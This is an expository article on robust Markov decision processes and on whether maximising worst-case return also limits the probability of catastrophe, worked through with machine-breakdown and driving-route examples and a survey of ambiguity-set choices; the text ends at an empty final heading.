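# Worst-case return in robust Markov decision processes as a stand-in for avoiding catastrophe

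## Planning against the worst plausible model

A robust Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent that has to choose actions over time without knowing exactly how the world will respond. The planner writes down a set of plausible models of the world, evaluates each way of behaving under the model least favourable to it, and picks the behaviour with the best worst-case result. This sometimes keeps the agent out of disasters it cannot recover from, depending on what exactly the planner maximises.

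### Markov decision processes

Robust Markov decision processes extend the ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), which operations researchers have used since the 1950s for problems such as managing inventory. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, rewards, and a table of transition probabilities. At each step the agent picks an action and collects a reward, and the table gives the chance of each possible next state. Those chances depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for picking the action in each state.

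The usual yardstick for a policy is its discounted return, the sum of rewards over a run with later rewards counting for less. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the expected return of policy $\pi$ under transition probabilities $P$ is

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the possible random outcomes of a run. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the run ends at any given step, an interpretation that goes back to the first MDPs (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*). With $\gamma=0.99$, a run then lasts 100 steps on average.

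A planner who knows $P$ exactly has an easy problem. Write $v(s)$ for the best expected return from state $s$. These values satisfy the Bellman equation,

$$v(s)=\max_a \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big],$$

in which the value of a state is the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands, for the best choice of action. Value iteration solves the equation by repetition: start with any guess for $v$, put it into the right-hand side, and take the result as the new guess. Each round shrinks the largest error by at least the factor $\gamma$. Once the values have settled, the maximising action in each state gives an optimal policy, and this policy needs neither memory nor randomness.

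### A machine that can break

A machine has two states, Working and Broken. In Working, the operator can maintain the machine for a reward of 0.9 per step or run it hard for a reward of 1 per step. Broken is absorbing, meaning that the machine never leaves it, and gives a reward of 0 per step. The discount factor is 0.99. The hazard, $h$, is the probability that the machine breaks in a single step.

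Suppose the operator always takes the same action, with reward $r$ and hazard $h$. The value $V$ of a working machine is the reward now plus $\gamma$ times what follows, and what follows is $V$ with probability $1-h$ and nothing with probability $h$. So $V=r+\gamma(1-h)V$, and hence

$$V=\frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-h)}.$$

The nominal model is the planner's best single estimate of the transition probabilities, from data or a simulator. In this example, it gives maintenance a hazard of 0 and hard running a hazard of 0.005. Maintaining is worth 0.9/0.01 = 90 and running hard is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.995), or about 66.9, so the operator should maintain. Later sections change the hazards but keep the rewards and the discount factor.

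Running hard is the better policy when its hazard is below about 0.0011 per step, or one breakdown in roughly 890 steps. If the nominal figure of 0.005 came from one breakdown in a log of 200 steps of hard running, it is unreliable. Even if 0.005 is exactly right, a log of that length has a 37% chance of showing no breakdowns. The estimated hazard would then be 0, and running hard would appear to be worth 100. The operator would run hard indefinitely, for a true value of 66.9, when a policy worth 90 was available.

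### From one model to a set of models

Planners took up the robust version because of this fragility. Iyengar (2002; journal version 2005), in *Robust dynamic programming*, observed that practitioners estimated transition probabilities from historical data and then planned as if the estimates were the truth, although the optimal policy is quite sensitive to errors in them. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) gave the same reason in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, also began with these two problems and thought they left ordinary MDP solutions of limited practical use. A model can also be wrong for reasons other than statistical error. Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that learns in a simulator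 and then has to work in a real environment that differs from it, in which case more simulator data would not help.

The remedy is to replace the single table $P$ by a set $\mathcal{P}$ of tables that the planner treats as possible. This is the ambiguity set; many authors call it the uncertainty set. The worst-case return of a policy is the lowest expected return it gets under any model in the set, and the robust problem is to make that as high as possible:

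$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;R(\pi,P).$$

A policy that solves this problem is called a maximin policy. The literature often describes the problem as a game in which the planner chooses a policy first and an adversary, sometimes called Nature, then chooses the model in the set that gives that policy the lowest return. The adversary represents the minimization and does not imply that the world is hostile.

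The ambiguity set can be built from data. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem construct a confidence region that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability, say 95%, and look for the policy with the highest worst-case return over that region. With that probability, the policy's true expected return is no lower than its worst-case return. For the operator with the clean log of 200 steps, a hazard of 0.015 per step would still produce such a log about one time in twenty, so a reasonable ambiguity set includes every hazard of hard running from 0 to 0.015. There are many other ways to construct the set, and they differ considerably in which disasters they include.

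### Robust value iteration

To solve the robust problem efficiently, planners usually require the ambiguity set to be rectangular, meaning that the worst model can be chosen separately for each state and action. The worst case for one state and action then does not limit how bad the others can be. A weaker version allows a separate choice for each state but lets the actions within a state be linked. For example, if a worn bearing of unknown quality sets the hazard under both gentle and hard running, the two hazards rise and fall together, and the weaker version can represent that. With separate choices for each state and action, some maximin policy is always deterministic. Under the weaker condition, the best policy may have to randomise, as Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) point out in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*.

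Rectangularity lets the planner carry the Bellman equation over almost unchanged. A minimum over next-state probabilities goes inside the maximum over actions:

$$v(s)=\max_a\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big].$$

The operator with the clean log is sure that a maintained machine does not break. Suppose one round for this operator starts with a guess of 50 for Working and 0 for Broken.

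1. For running hard, find the worst hazard between 0 and 0.015. The quantity to minimise is 1 + 0.99 × (1 − h) × 50, which falls as h rises, so the minimum is at h = 0.015 and comes to 49.76.
2. For maintaining, the set holds a single model, and the result is 0.9 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.4.
3. Take the larger. The new guess for Working is 50.4, and the action is to maintain.

At this point, ordinary value iteration with the estimated hazard of 0 would have valued running hard at 50.5 and chosen it. If robust value iteration starts from a guess of zero everywhere, running hard is also the better choice for the first eight rounds, when the calculation covers only a few steps and there is little future return to lose. From the ninth round on, maintenance is better, and the value climbs towards 90. Always running hard has a worst-case return of 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.985), about 40.2.

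In the machine example, the inner minimum is trivial because only one number can vary. With more next states, the probabilities must still add up to 1, which limits how bad the worst model can be. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) gives a case with two next states, one with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 and the other between 0.2 and 0.4. The first probability can fall only to 0.6, because the second cannot rise above 0.4. For several natural families of sets, this inner problem takes little computation to solve. *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, the conference version of Nilim and El Ghaoui's work, reports that it increases the computation over the ordinary calculation by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy wanted.

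A rectangular set in Iyengar's sense lets the worst model change every time the agent returns to the same state, though one might object that a machine's true hazard is a fixed number. Iyengar proved that if a policy always acts the same way in the same state, its worst-case value is the same whether the adversary must commit to one model or may keep switching, since the most damaging reply to a fixed rule is itself fixed. The difference does matter for policies that learn. In an example from Grand-Clément, one of two actions in a start state leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0, after which the agent returns to the start. The ambiguity set holds just two models, which disagree about which action is the good one. The best policy without memory tosses a fair coin each time and, at a discount factor of 0.99, has a return of about 24.9. A policy with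 memory can toss the coin once, see which state it reaches, and take the right action from then on, for a return of about 49.3. If the adversary could switch models between visits, the first visit would teach the agent nothing. Rectangularity therefore adds caution, which belongs with the other complaints about overly cautious policies.

Without rectangularity the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that a fast general algorithm for it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found one. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed that it stays NP-hard even when the uncertainty set is convex. Even computing the worst-case return of one given policy can be NP-hard, which Grand-Clément proves by turning a well-known puzzle into a robust MDP. The puzzle is to decide whether a network of places and one-way roads has a round trip that visits every place exactly once. In the MDP, the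 agent has no choices, starts in one place, and receives a reward of 1 each time it is there and 0 elsewhere. The adversary picks the probabilities of taking each road, under the condition that the probabilities flowing into every place also add up to 1. That condition ties the places together and breaks rectangularity. The adversary lowers the return by keeping the agent away from its starting place for as long as possible. With $n$ places, the worst-case return reaches its lowest conceivable value, $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, exactly when the full round trip exists, so computing it would solve the puzzle.

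### The average inside the worst case

The robust objective treats two kinds of uncertainty differently. Badings and colleagues use the standard names for them. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more data would reduce, such as knowing only that a car's mass is between 950 and 1050 kg. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that would remain even if the model were exactly right. The robust planner takes the worst case over models, which covers epistemic uncertainty, but within each model it still averages the return over aleatoric uncertainty.

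The value of 66.9 for running hard under the nominal model is an average across machines whose returns vary widely. About one machine in twenty breaks within the first ten steps and collects less than 10, while a machine that lasts for several hundred steps collects close to 100. A machine that earned 0.669 per step and could never break would have the same value, so the value alone is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

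For some purposes the difference is the whole point. Define a catastrophe as entry into a state, or a set of states, that the agent cannot leave and that the designer wants it never to reach. For the machine this is Broken. A designer whose main concern is catastrophe has a more direct quantity to look at, the worst-case catastrophe probability: the highest probability of catastrophe that a policy has under any model in the ambiguity set,

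$$\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{P}^{\pi,P}(\text{the agent enters a catastrophic state}).$$

Badings and colleagues present the two objectives. One maximises the worst-case expected return, and the other maximises the worst-case probability that a run satisfies a stated property, such as reaching a target without passing through a bad state. The probability of a breakdown is informative only over a limited time span, because any constant positive hazard makes a breakdown certain over an unlimited run. Over 100 steps, always running hard breaks the machine with probability 39% under the nominal hazard of 0.005 and 78% under the worst hazard in the clean-log set, 0.015. Always maintaining gives a breakdown probability of zero under both hazards.

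In that example, maintenance has both the higher worst-case return, 90 against 40.2, and the lower worst-case probability of catastrophe, so the planner chose the safer policy even though it computed only the return. The ambiguity set alone does not determine whether the two measures agree. If the reward for running hard had been 3 a step instead of 1, its worst-case return over the same set of hazards would have been about 121, and the maximin policy would have been to run the machine hard until it broke.

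## What a high worst-case return says about the chance of catastrophe

### Where the two measures coincide

Maximising the worst-case return also minimises the worst-case probability of catastrophe if the reward depends only on whether a catastrophe happened. Suppose that every run ends in either a catastrophe or a normal finish. A normal finish pays 1, nothing else pays anything, and there is no discounting. The return of a run is then 1 or 0, and its average under a model $P$ is the probability of a normal finish:

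$$R(\pi,P)=1-\mathbb{P}^{\pi,P}(\text{catastrophe}).$$

The model with the lowest return is therefore the model with the most catastrophes, and

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi,P)=1-\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\mathbb{P}^{\pi,P}(\text{catastrophe}).$$

For any ambiguity set, a policy with a worst-case return of 0.98 has a worst-case catastrophe probability of exactly 0.02. If the set is rectangular, the planner can also use the algorithm from the previous section. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) notes that the robust Bellman equations for reaching a target have the same form as those for collecting reward. The planner fixes the value at 1 in finished states and 0 in catastrophic ones, then repeats the max-min step everywhere else.

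Without the assumption that every run ends, 1 minus the return is only an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, because an agent that wanders forever collects 0, just like an agent that crashes. Some evaluators deliberately combine the two failures. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, a procedure for testing policies whose inner workings the tester cannot see, count an episode as failed if the agent misses its goal or exceeds a safety budget. Otherwise, they point out, an agent could reach zero safety violations by ending every episode immediately.

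Discounted return can also give an exact probability, if $1-\gamma$ is again treated as the chance that a run ends at each step. When a working machine earns a reward of 1 per step and a broken one earns 0, $(1-\gamma)V$ is the probability that the run ends before the machine breaks. Running hard at the nominal hazard of 0.005 had a value of 66.9 with $\gamma = 0.99$, so 66.9% of runs end with the machine intact.

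The equality fails once the reward also depends on something else, such as speed or output. Two runs without a catastrophe can then have different returns, and a low average return may come from a few catastrophes or from many mediocre runs.

### A bound for episodes

The worst-case return still limits the probability of catastrophe if the designer knows how far apart good and bad runs are. Suppose a run that contains a catastrophe returns at most $-M$ and any other run returns at most $G$, where $G$ is greater than $-M$. Take any model $P$ in the ambiguity set and write $p$ for the policy's probability of catastrophe under it. Then

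$$R(\pi,P)\;\le\;-pM+(1-p)G\;=\;G-p\,(G+M).$$

Rearranging gives $p\le (G-R(\pi,P))/(G+M)$. The return under $P$ is at least the worst-case return, $W(\pi)$, so under every model in the set

$$p\;\le\;\frac{G-W(\pi)}{G+M}.$$

The bound applies even to the model in which catastrophe is most likely, which may not be the model with the lowest return. If the planner built the set from data so that it contains the true model with 95% probability, the bound holds for the real system with at least 95% confidence. Rewards collected before the catastrophe count towards $-M$. For example, if an agent can collect a reward of 30 and then receive $-50$ for crashing, $-M$ is $-20$.

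A driver has two routes. Without a catastrophe, the shortcut has a return of 10 and the long way has a return of 8. The probability of catastrophe is at most 0.1 on the shortcut and at most 0.001 on the long way. The table compares the routes when a catastrophe has a return of 0 and when it has a return of −90, with $G=10$ in both cases.

| Catastrophe pays | Route | Worst-case return | Worst-case catastrophe probability | Bound |
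|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Shortcut | 9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | Long way | 7.99 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| −90 | Shortcut | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| −90 | Long way | 7.90 | 0.001 | 0.021 |

When a catastrophe has a return of 0, the maximin policy takes the shortcut, which is a hundred times more likely to end in catastrophe. The bound on the probability of catastrophe is exact for the shortcut, because its runs return either 10 or 0. For the long way, it is 200 times too high. An average return of 7.99 could come from runs that nearly always return 8, or from runs that return 10 four times in five and otherwise end in catastrophe, and the bound must hold in both cases. A planner who knows that the long way never returns more than 8 can set $G=8$ for that route, which lowers the bound to 0.001, the exact value. With the same $G$ for both routes, the bound ranks them by worst-case return and so makes the shortcut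 look safer.

When a catastrophe scores −90, the long way is clearly the better choice. If the penalty is below about 10.2, roughly the return from one successful trip by the shortcut, the driver takes the shortcut and gives up safety for the extra 2 points.

The same inequality shows how large a penalty has to be to guarantee a given level of safety. Suppose the driver can also stay at home for a certain 5. The maximin policy then has a worst-case return of at least 5, whatever the penalty, and its worst-case catastrophe probability is at most 5/(10 + M). To push this down to 0.001, the designer needs a penalty of 4,990. In general, if a safe fallback returns at least $L$ under every model, a penalty of

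$$M\;\ge\;\frac{G-L}{\delta}-G$$

keeps the catastrophe probability of the maximin policy at or below $\delta$. This is a cautious figure, since a penalty of 10.2 was already enough to move the driver to a route with a probability of 0.001. But the designer can compute it without knowing the catastrophe probability of any route, only the payoffs and the fallback. It does require a fallback that is safe under every model in the set.

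A common method is to put a large penalty on an absorbing failure state. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a way to encode limits that the agent must respect at every step, such as the maximum torque of a robot's motors. Under the bound, the penalty must be large relative to the ordinary rewards divided by the tolerated probability of failure.

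### Discounting and late breakdowns

Suppose the operator's clean log of hard running has grown from 200 steps to 3,000. By the same reckoning as before, the hazard of running hard now lies anywhere from 0 to 0.001. The worst-case return of always running hard is

$$\frac{1}{1-0.99\times 0.999}\approx 91.0,$$

against 90 for maintaining the machine, which never breaks. The maximin policy is to run hard. Under the worst hazard, the machine then breaks within 1,000 steps with probability $1-0.999^{1000}$, or 63%.

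The calculation is correct, and the result follows from the discount factor. Running hard earns an extra 0.1 per step, which is worth 10 in discounted terms if the machine never breaks. Breakdowns at a hazard of 0.001 reduce the return by about 9. The loss is this small because most breakdowns come late. Breaking after $T$ steps lowers the return by $100\times 0.99^{T}$ compared with never breaking. Half of the machines last beyond step 693, and a breakdown at that point lowers the return by about 0.09, less than a tenth of the reward for a single step.

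If $\gamma$ is the chance of continuing at each step, runs last 100 steps on average and 9% of them end in a breakdown. The 9% figure applies to an operator who will need the machine for about 100 steps. An operator who expects to need it for 1,000 steps should use a discount factor of 0.999, which gives a worst-case return of about 500 for running hard and 900 for maintaining. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to just 0.992 is enough to make maintenance better, by 112.5 to 111.2.

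The bound from the previous subsection weakens in the same way. If the machine breaks within the first 100 steps, the run returns at most 63.4, and a run without a breakdown returns at most 100. A worst-case return of 91.0 therefore implies that the probability of a breakdown in the first 100 steps is at most 25%, while the true worst-case probability is 9.5%. Over longer periods, the maximum returns with and without a breakdown get closer together, so the bound rises. Beyond about 240 steps it exceeds 100% and gives no information.

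The operator can also add a penalty for breakdowns to the reward. If the penalty is $C$ when the machine breaks, the worst-case return of running hard is $(1-0.001\,C)/0.01099$, which falls below 90 when $C$ exceeds about 10.9. A penalty of 11 therefore makes the operator maintain the machine, while a penalty of 10 leaves it running hard, with the same 63% chance of breakdown. Grand-Clément points out that multiplying all rewards by a positive constant does not change which policies are optimal, so the size of the penalty matters only relative to the reward of 1 per step. A penalty of 11 equals the reward from eleven steps of running hard, which is small for a machine that should last hundreds of steps. The penalty is also discounted, so a breakdown at step 693 lowers the return by only about 0.01 in present value. A penalty of 11 is enough in this example because the two policies had nearly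 equal worst-case returns without it.

### The worst model for return can have fewer disasters

In the machine example, a higher hazard both lowers the return and raises the probability of a breakdown, so the same model is worst for both. In other problems, the model with the lowest return can differ from the model with the highest probability of catastrophe. Suppose a third route crosses a bridge that may be closed. If it is closed, the driver turns back and the return is 2. If it is open, the driver crosses and the return is 10, unless the crossing ends in a catastrophe, which happens 5% of the time and gives a return of 0. The only uncertain number is the probability that the bridge is closed, which lies between 0 and 0.5.

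The average return is 9.5 when the bridge is open and 2 when it is closed, so the lowest return, 5.75, comes from the model in which the bridge is closed half the time. The probability of catastrophe in that model is 2.5%. Catastrophe is most likely in the model in which the bridge is always open, where its probability is 5% and the return is 9.5. Simulating the policy in the model with the lowest return would therefore give an estimate of about half the worst-case probability of catastrophe.

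A penalty fixes this only if it is large enough. With a catastrophe at −90, an open bridge is still worth 5 and a closed one 2, so the model with the worst return still closes the bridge half the time. An open bridge is worth less than a closed one only when the penalty exceeds 150, and then the model with the worst return also has the highest chance of catastrophe.

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, with two states and one uncertain probability that lies in an interval. The agent earns reward only in the first state, so the model that most often sends it to the second state is worst for the reward. The model at the other end of the interval is worst for a second quantity, which the agent has to keep above a limit. Work on robust problems with such limits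 therefore takes the worst case separately for each quantity, as *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) does. On the bridge route, taking separate worst cases is more pessimistic. The worst-case return is 3.5 when the reward includes the penalty of 90, but taking the worst return without the penalty, 5.75, and subtracting 90 times the worst catastrophe probability gives 1.25.

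### Preferences that a return may not express

Badings and colleagues doubt that a robust objective is always the right one. They write that where certain catastrophic events must be avoided, a robust approach "may be insufficient to describe ...", and they point to methods that block risky actions outright. They add that a cost means something different from a negative reward, so the two are hard to combine into one number.

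In the example with two routes, when a catastrophe had a reward of 0, the planner correctly computed the maximin policy, but many designers would still reject that policy. A penalty sets an exchange rate between disasters and ordinary gains, and a designer who would refuse the shortcut however much reward it added has no such rate in mind. But if a problem has finitely many policies, any penalty above some threshold ensures that the policy with the highest worst-case return also has the lowest worst-case probability of catastrophe, at least in episodes without discounting. The return can therefore represent that designer's preference if the penalty is large enough. The objection of Badings and colleagues is strongest when the reward describes only the task, which is how designers often write it.

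A guarantee can also take the worst case over outcomes instead of averages. In *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, Simeone (2026) considers an agent that draws up a set of outcomes containing the true one with probability at least $1-\alpha$, then picks the action whose worst result within the set is best. He proves that the agent gets at least that result with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Suppose the driver knows that the probability of catastrophe is 0.1 on the shortcut and 0.001 on the long way. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the set may leave out a catastrophe on the long way but must include one on the shortcut. The guarantee is then 8 for the long way and 0 for the shortcut, so the driver takes the long way even without a penalty for catastrophe. With $\alpha$ at 10%, the set may also leave out the catastrophe on the shortcut, whose guarantee rises to 10, and the driver takes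 the shortcut again. Unlike an average, this guarantee applies to a single run, but it ignores any catastrophe with probability at most $\alpha$. Criteria that average over the worst few per cent of runs are closely related.

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, keep the reward and give safety a separate value. Each state has a safety margin, which is negative if the state counts as a failure. The task value adds up future rewards, so ten good trips can offset one crash. The safety value instead follows the smallest margin along the way, so a large margin later cannot make up for a negative one now. Their method caps the task value by the safety value and trains a single policy on the result, against an adversary that disturbs the system. They report almost no safety violations in simulated control tasks after training.

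### Experiments that measure both

GS and colleagues measured reward and failure for the same policies. They trained four policies on each of three simulated robot tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. Two were trained with PPO and TRPO, standard algorithms that learn from reward alone. The other two were trained with "Lagrangian" versions of these algorithms, which add a penalty for safety cost and raise it while the cost exceeds a limit. After training, they added random noise to the actions, the observations or both, and ran 10,000 episodes for each policy and noise setting. An episode failed if the agent missed its goal or accumulated more than 100 units of safety cost.

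The table gives results for the task in which a point-shaped robot must reach a goal. Mild noise affects only the actions, at 5% of their range. Strong noise affects actions and observations, each at 10%.

| Policy | Mean reward, mild noise | Failure rate, mild noise | Mean reward, strong noise | Failure rate, strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 26.99 | 12.1% | 2.54 | 37.9% |
| PPO | 26.45 | 10.9% | 2.01 | 47.9% |
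| TRPO-Lagrangian | 21.72 | 3.1% | 0.95 | 68.2% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 11.10 | 8.1% | 0.62 | 78.7% |

Under mild noise, the policy with the highest reward fails most often, about four times as often as TRPO-Lagrangian. Under strong noise, policies with higher reward fail less often, and the two trained without a safety penalty fail least. If the set of possible worlds contains only these two settings, every policy has both its lowest reward and its highest failure rate under strong noise, so ranking the four policies by worst-case reward gives the same order as ranking them by worst-case failure rate.

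That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because failure includes missing the goal, which also lowers the reward. For a task with a simulated car, GS and colleagues report missed goals and safety violations separately. Without noise, the PPO policy always completed the task and exceeded the safety budget in 19.5% of episodes. With 10% noise on the observations, it missed the goal in 80.7% of episodes but exceeded the budget in only 13.8%. Its highest rate of safety violations, 20.4%, came with noise on the actions alone, when it still completed the task every time. As in the closed-bridge example, the conditions that were worst for the task were not the worst for safety. For TRPO and PPO-Lagrangian, however, the two kinds of failure rose together.

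Task performance alone may reveal little about safety, as in a task with a four-legged robot. Without any noise, TRPO failed the task in 1.5% of episodes and TRPO-Lagrangian in 0.8%. But TRPO exceeded the safety budget in 99.8% of episodes, while TRPO-Lagrangian never exceeded it in 10,000 episodes.

Measuring failure directly can also give a much tighter statistical guarantee. For TRPO-Lagrangian on the point-robot task with mild noise, GS and colleagues could certify from their 10,000 episodes that the failure rate was at most 3.5%, close to the measured 3.1%. They could certify only that the mean reward was at least −278, far below the measured 21.7. The reward limit is so loose because their method allows for the wide range of returns an episode could conceivably have, whereas an episode can only fail or not fail. Putting such a loose limit into the bound on catastrophe would give nothing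 useful.

These results are limited evidence about worst-case planning because GS and colleagues trained each policy only once, exceeding a cost budget is not the same as entering a state that the agent can never leave, and none of the four algorithms maximises a worst-case return. Studies that do train under disturbances tend to add an explicit safety limit. In *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained under perturbed dynamics to control a simulated running robot kept its cost below the limit in a perturbed test and earned the highest reward of the methods compared, although it had earned less during training. In a grid world, Ma and colleagues found that their robust method stayed within its safety constraints, while a non-robust one could break them in the worst case. Both algorithms included the safety limit in what they optimised, so the results do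 not show what worst-case return would have achieved by itself.

None of these experiments measures both the worst-case return and the worst-case rate of catastrophe of a policy trained only to maximise worst-case return. Much of what such a test needs now exists. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 17 robust learning algorithms in one software library and tested them over 273 kinds of disturbance. The robust methods did better than standard ones on average, but both did markedly worse as the disturbances grew, and the kind of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it would do well. One of the algorithms, RFQI, learns from a fixed set of data using a version of robust value iteration. The library lists it under offline learning, separately from the methods that work with a cost budget.

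## Which catastrophes the ambiguity set contains

Worst-case return and worst-case catastrophe probability are both taken only over the models in the ambiguity set. If no model in the set allows the machine to break, the worst-case breakdown probability is zero, however often real machines break. Until now the operator has been sure that a maintained machine never breaks. Suppose instead that the only evidence is a log of 300 maintenance steps without a breakdown. The model includes a Broken state because the operator knows that machines can break, but the estimated hazard of maintenance is 0. Whether any model in the set allows a maintained machine to break then depends on how the operator builds the set.

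### Five sets from one log

Many ambiguity sets are balls around an estimate. *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (Zhou and Wei, 2026) gives the usual form as the set of next-state distributions $P$ with $D(P,\hat P)\le\sigma$, where $\hat P$ is the estimate, $\sigma$ is the radius, and $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are. It lists total variation, Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and chi-square divergence as possible choices of $D$. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the choice of $D$ can matter more than the radius.

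A KL ball contains the models with

$$\mathrm{KL}(P,\hat P)=\sum_{s'}P(s')\ln\frac{P(s')}{\hat P(s')}\le r.$$

If $P$ gives maintenance a hazard $h$ above zero, the term for Broken in the KL divergence is $h\ln(h/0)$, which is infinite. No finite radius admits such a model, so the largest hazard in the set is 0. A chi-square ball, with $\sum_{s'}(P(s')-\hat P(s'))^2/\hat P(s')\le r$, also divides by the estimated probability, so it has the same result.

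A likelihood region keeps every model under which the log would not have been too improbable. A log of $n$ steps is $e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat P,P)}$ times as probable under $P$ as under the estimate. Keeping the models for which this ratio is at least 1/20 gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat P,P)=\sum_{s'}\hat P(s')\ln\frac{\hat P(s')}{P(s')}\le\frac{\ln 20}{n}.$$

This set differs from the KL ball only in the order of the two distributions. The term for Broken now has a weight of zero, which leaves $-\ln(1-h)\le\ln(20)/300$, so the hazard $h$ can be as high as 0.0099. At that hazard, the machine survives 300 steps about one time in twenty.

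A total variation ball limits how much probability the worst model can move, with $\tfrac12\sum_{s'}|P(s')-\hat P(s')|\le\rho$. For the machine, the left side equals $h$, so the hazard can be as high as the radius $\rho$.

A Wasserstein ball also takes into account how far the probability moves. The designer assigns a distance $d(s,s')$ to each pair of states, and the ball contains the models with

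$$\min_{T}\sum_{s,s'}T(s,s')\,d(s,s')\le r,$$

where $T(s,s')$ is the probability moved from $s$ to $s'$ in turning $\hat P$ into $P$. Moving $h$ from Working to Broken costs $h$ times the distance between them, so the hazard can be as high as the radius divided by that distance. A designer who places Broken far away because a breakdown is so serious therefore lowers the hazard that the set allows.

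| Set | Radius | Largest hazard of maintenance | Worst-case return of maintaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL ball | any | 0 | 90 |
| Chi-square ball | any | 0 | 90 |
| Likelihood region | ln(20)/300 | 0.0099 | 45.4 |
| Total variation ball | 0.01 | 0.01 | 45.2 |
| Wasserstein ball, Broken at distance 10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 81.9 |

The operator also has the log of 200 steps of hard running without a breakdown. With KL balls around both estimates, both hazards are 0 and the worst-case return is 100 for running hard and 90 for maintenance, so the maximin policy is to run hard, as it would be with no ambiguity set. With likelihood regions, the worst-case return is 40.5 for running hard (40.2 earlier, with the hazard rounded to 0.015) and 45.4 for maintenance, so the operator maintains the machine. Total variation balls of radius 0.01 around both estimates do contain breakdowns, but they give both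 actions the same hazard, and running hard has the higher worst-case return, 50.3 against 45.2. The likelihood regions favour maintenance only because its log is longer.

### Zero and almost zero

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a review, uses two terms from Bayraksan and Love to describe how distributions in an ambiguity set can differ from the estimate. "Popping" means giving positive probability to an outcome whose estimated probability is zero, and "suppressing" means giving zero probability to an outcome whose estimated probability is positive. Total variation allows both, and KL balls allow only suppressing. A likelihood region allows only popping, because a model that gives zero probability to anything in the log gives the whole log zero probability.

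The pattern follows from the form of the distances. Apart from Wasserstein, each can be written as $\sum_{s'}\hat P(s')\,\phi\big(P(s')/\hat P(s')\big)$ for some convex function $\phi$ with $\phi(1)=0$. Where the estimate is zero, *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) gives the standard convention that putting probability $x$ on that outcome adds $x$ times the limit of $\phi(t)/t$ as $t$ grows to the distance. This limit is infinite for KL, where $\phi(t)=t\ln t$, and for chi-square, where $\phi(t)=(t-1)^2$. For total variation, $\phi(t)=\tfrac12|t-1|$ and the limit is one half, so an unseen outcome adds only a finite amount to the distance.

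Not everyone applies this convention to total variation. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024, revised July 2026), Lu, Zhong and colleagues point out that earlier theoretical work on learning with total variation sets implicitly allowed only next states that the estimate already allows. Under that definition, a total variation ball around the clean log, like a KL ball, contains no breakdown. Lu and colleagues drop the restriction and show that the earlier results carry over. Whether a "total variation" guarantee covers unseen disasters therefore depends on which definition it uses.

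The review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) calls KL the most common divergence of this kind in robust MDPs, and traces its use to Iyengar and to Nilim and El Ghaoui. But the label "KL" doesn't specify the order of the two distributions, and one order excludes unseen outcomes. *DR-SAC* (2025), a robust version of a popular algorithm for continuous control, uses that order.

Some modellers want that exclusion. *Robust identification of drive-by sensing ride-hailing market with Points of Interest monitoring* (2026) chooses KL because KL prevents popping. The paper recommends allowing popping when expert opinion, surveys or knowledge of the field suggest plausible scenarios missing from the data. Catastrophes usually meet this condition, since a designer who has listed Broken as a state already believes that it can happen.

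One remedy is to avoid estimates of exactly zero. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Derman, Mankowitz and colleagues (2019) use a prior that acts like imaginary observations of every next state. With one imaginary observation each of Working and Broken, the estimated hazard after 300 clean steps is 1/302, or 0.0033. A KL ball around this estimate, with the same radius as the likelihood region, ln(20)/300, contains hazards up to 0.014.

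The KL ball is very sensitive to the estimated hazard. If the estimate is one in a million, the same radius allows a hazard of up to 0.0016, over 1,500 times higher. If the estimate is zero, it allows none. Raising the estimate from zero to one in a million lowers the worst-case return of maintaining from 90 to about 78, yet a learner would need something like a million steps to tell the two estimates apart. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) proves more generally that, with KL sets, small positive transition probabilities fundamentally limit how efficiently an agent can learn.

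### The coverage guarantee

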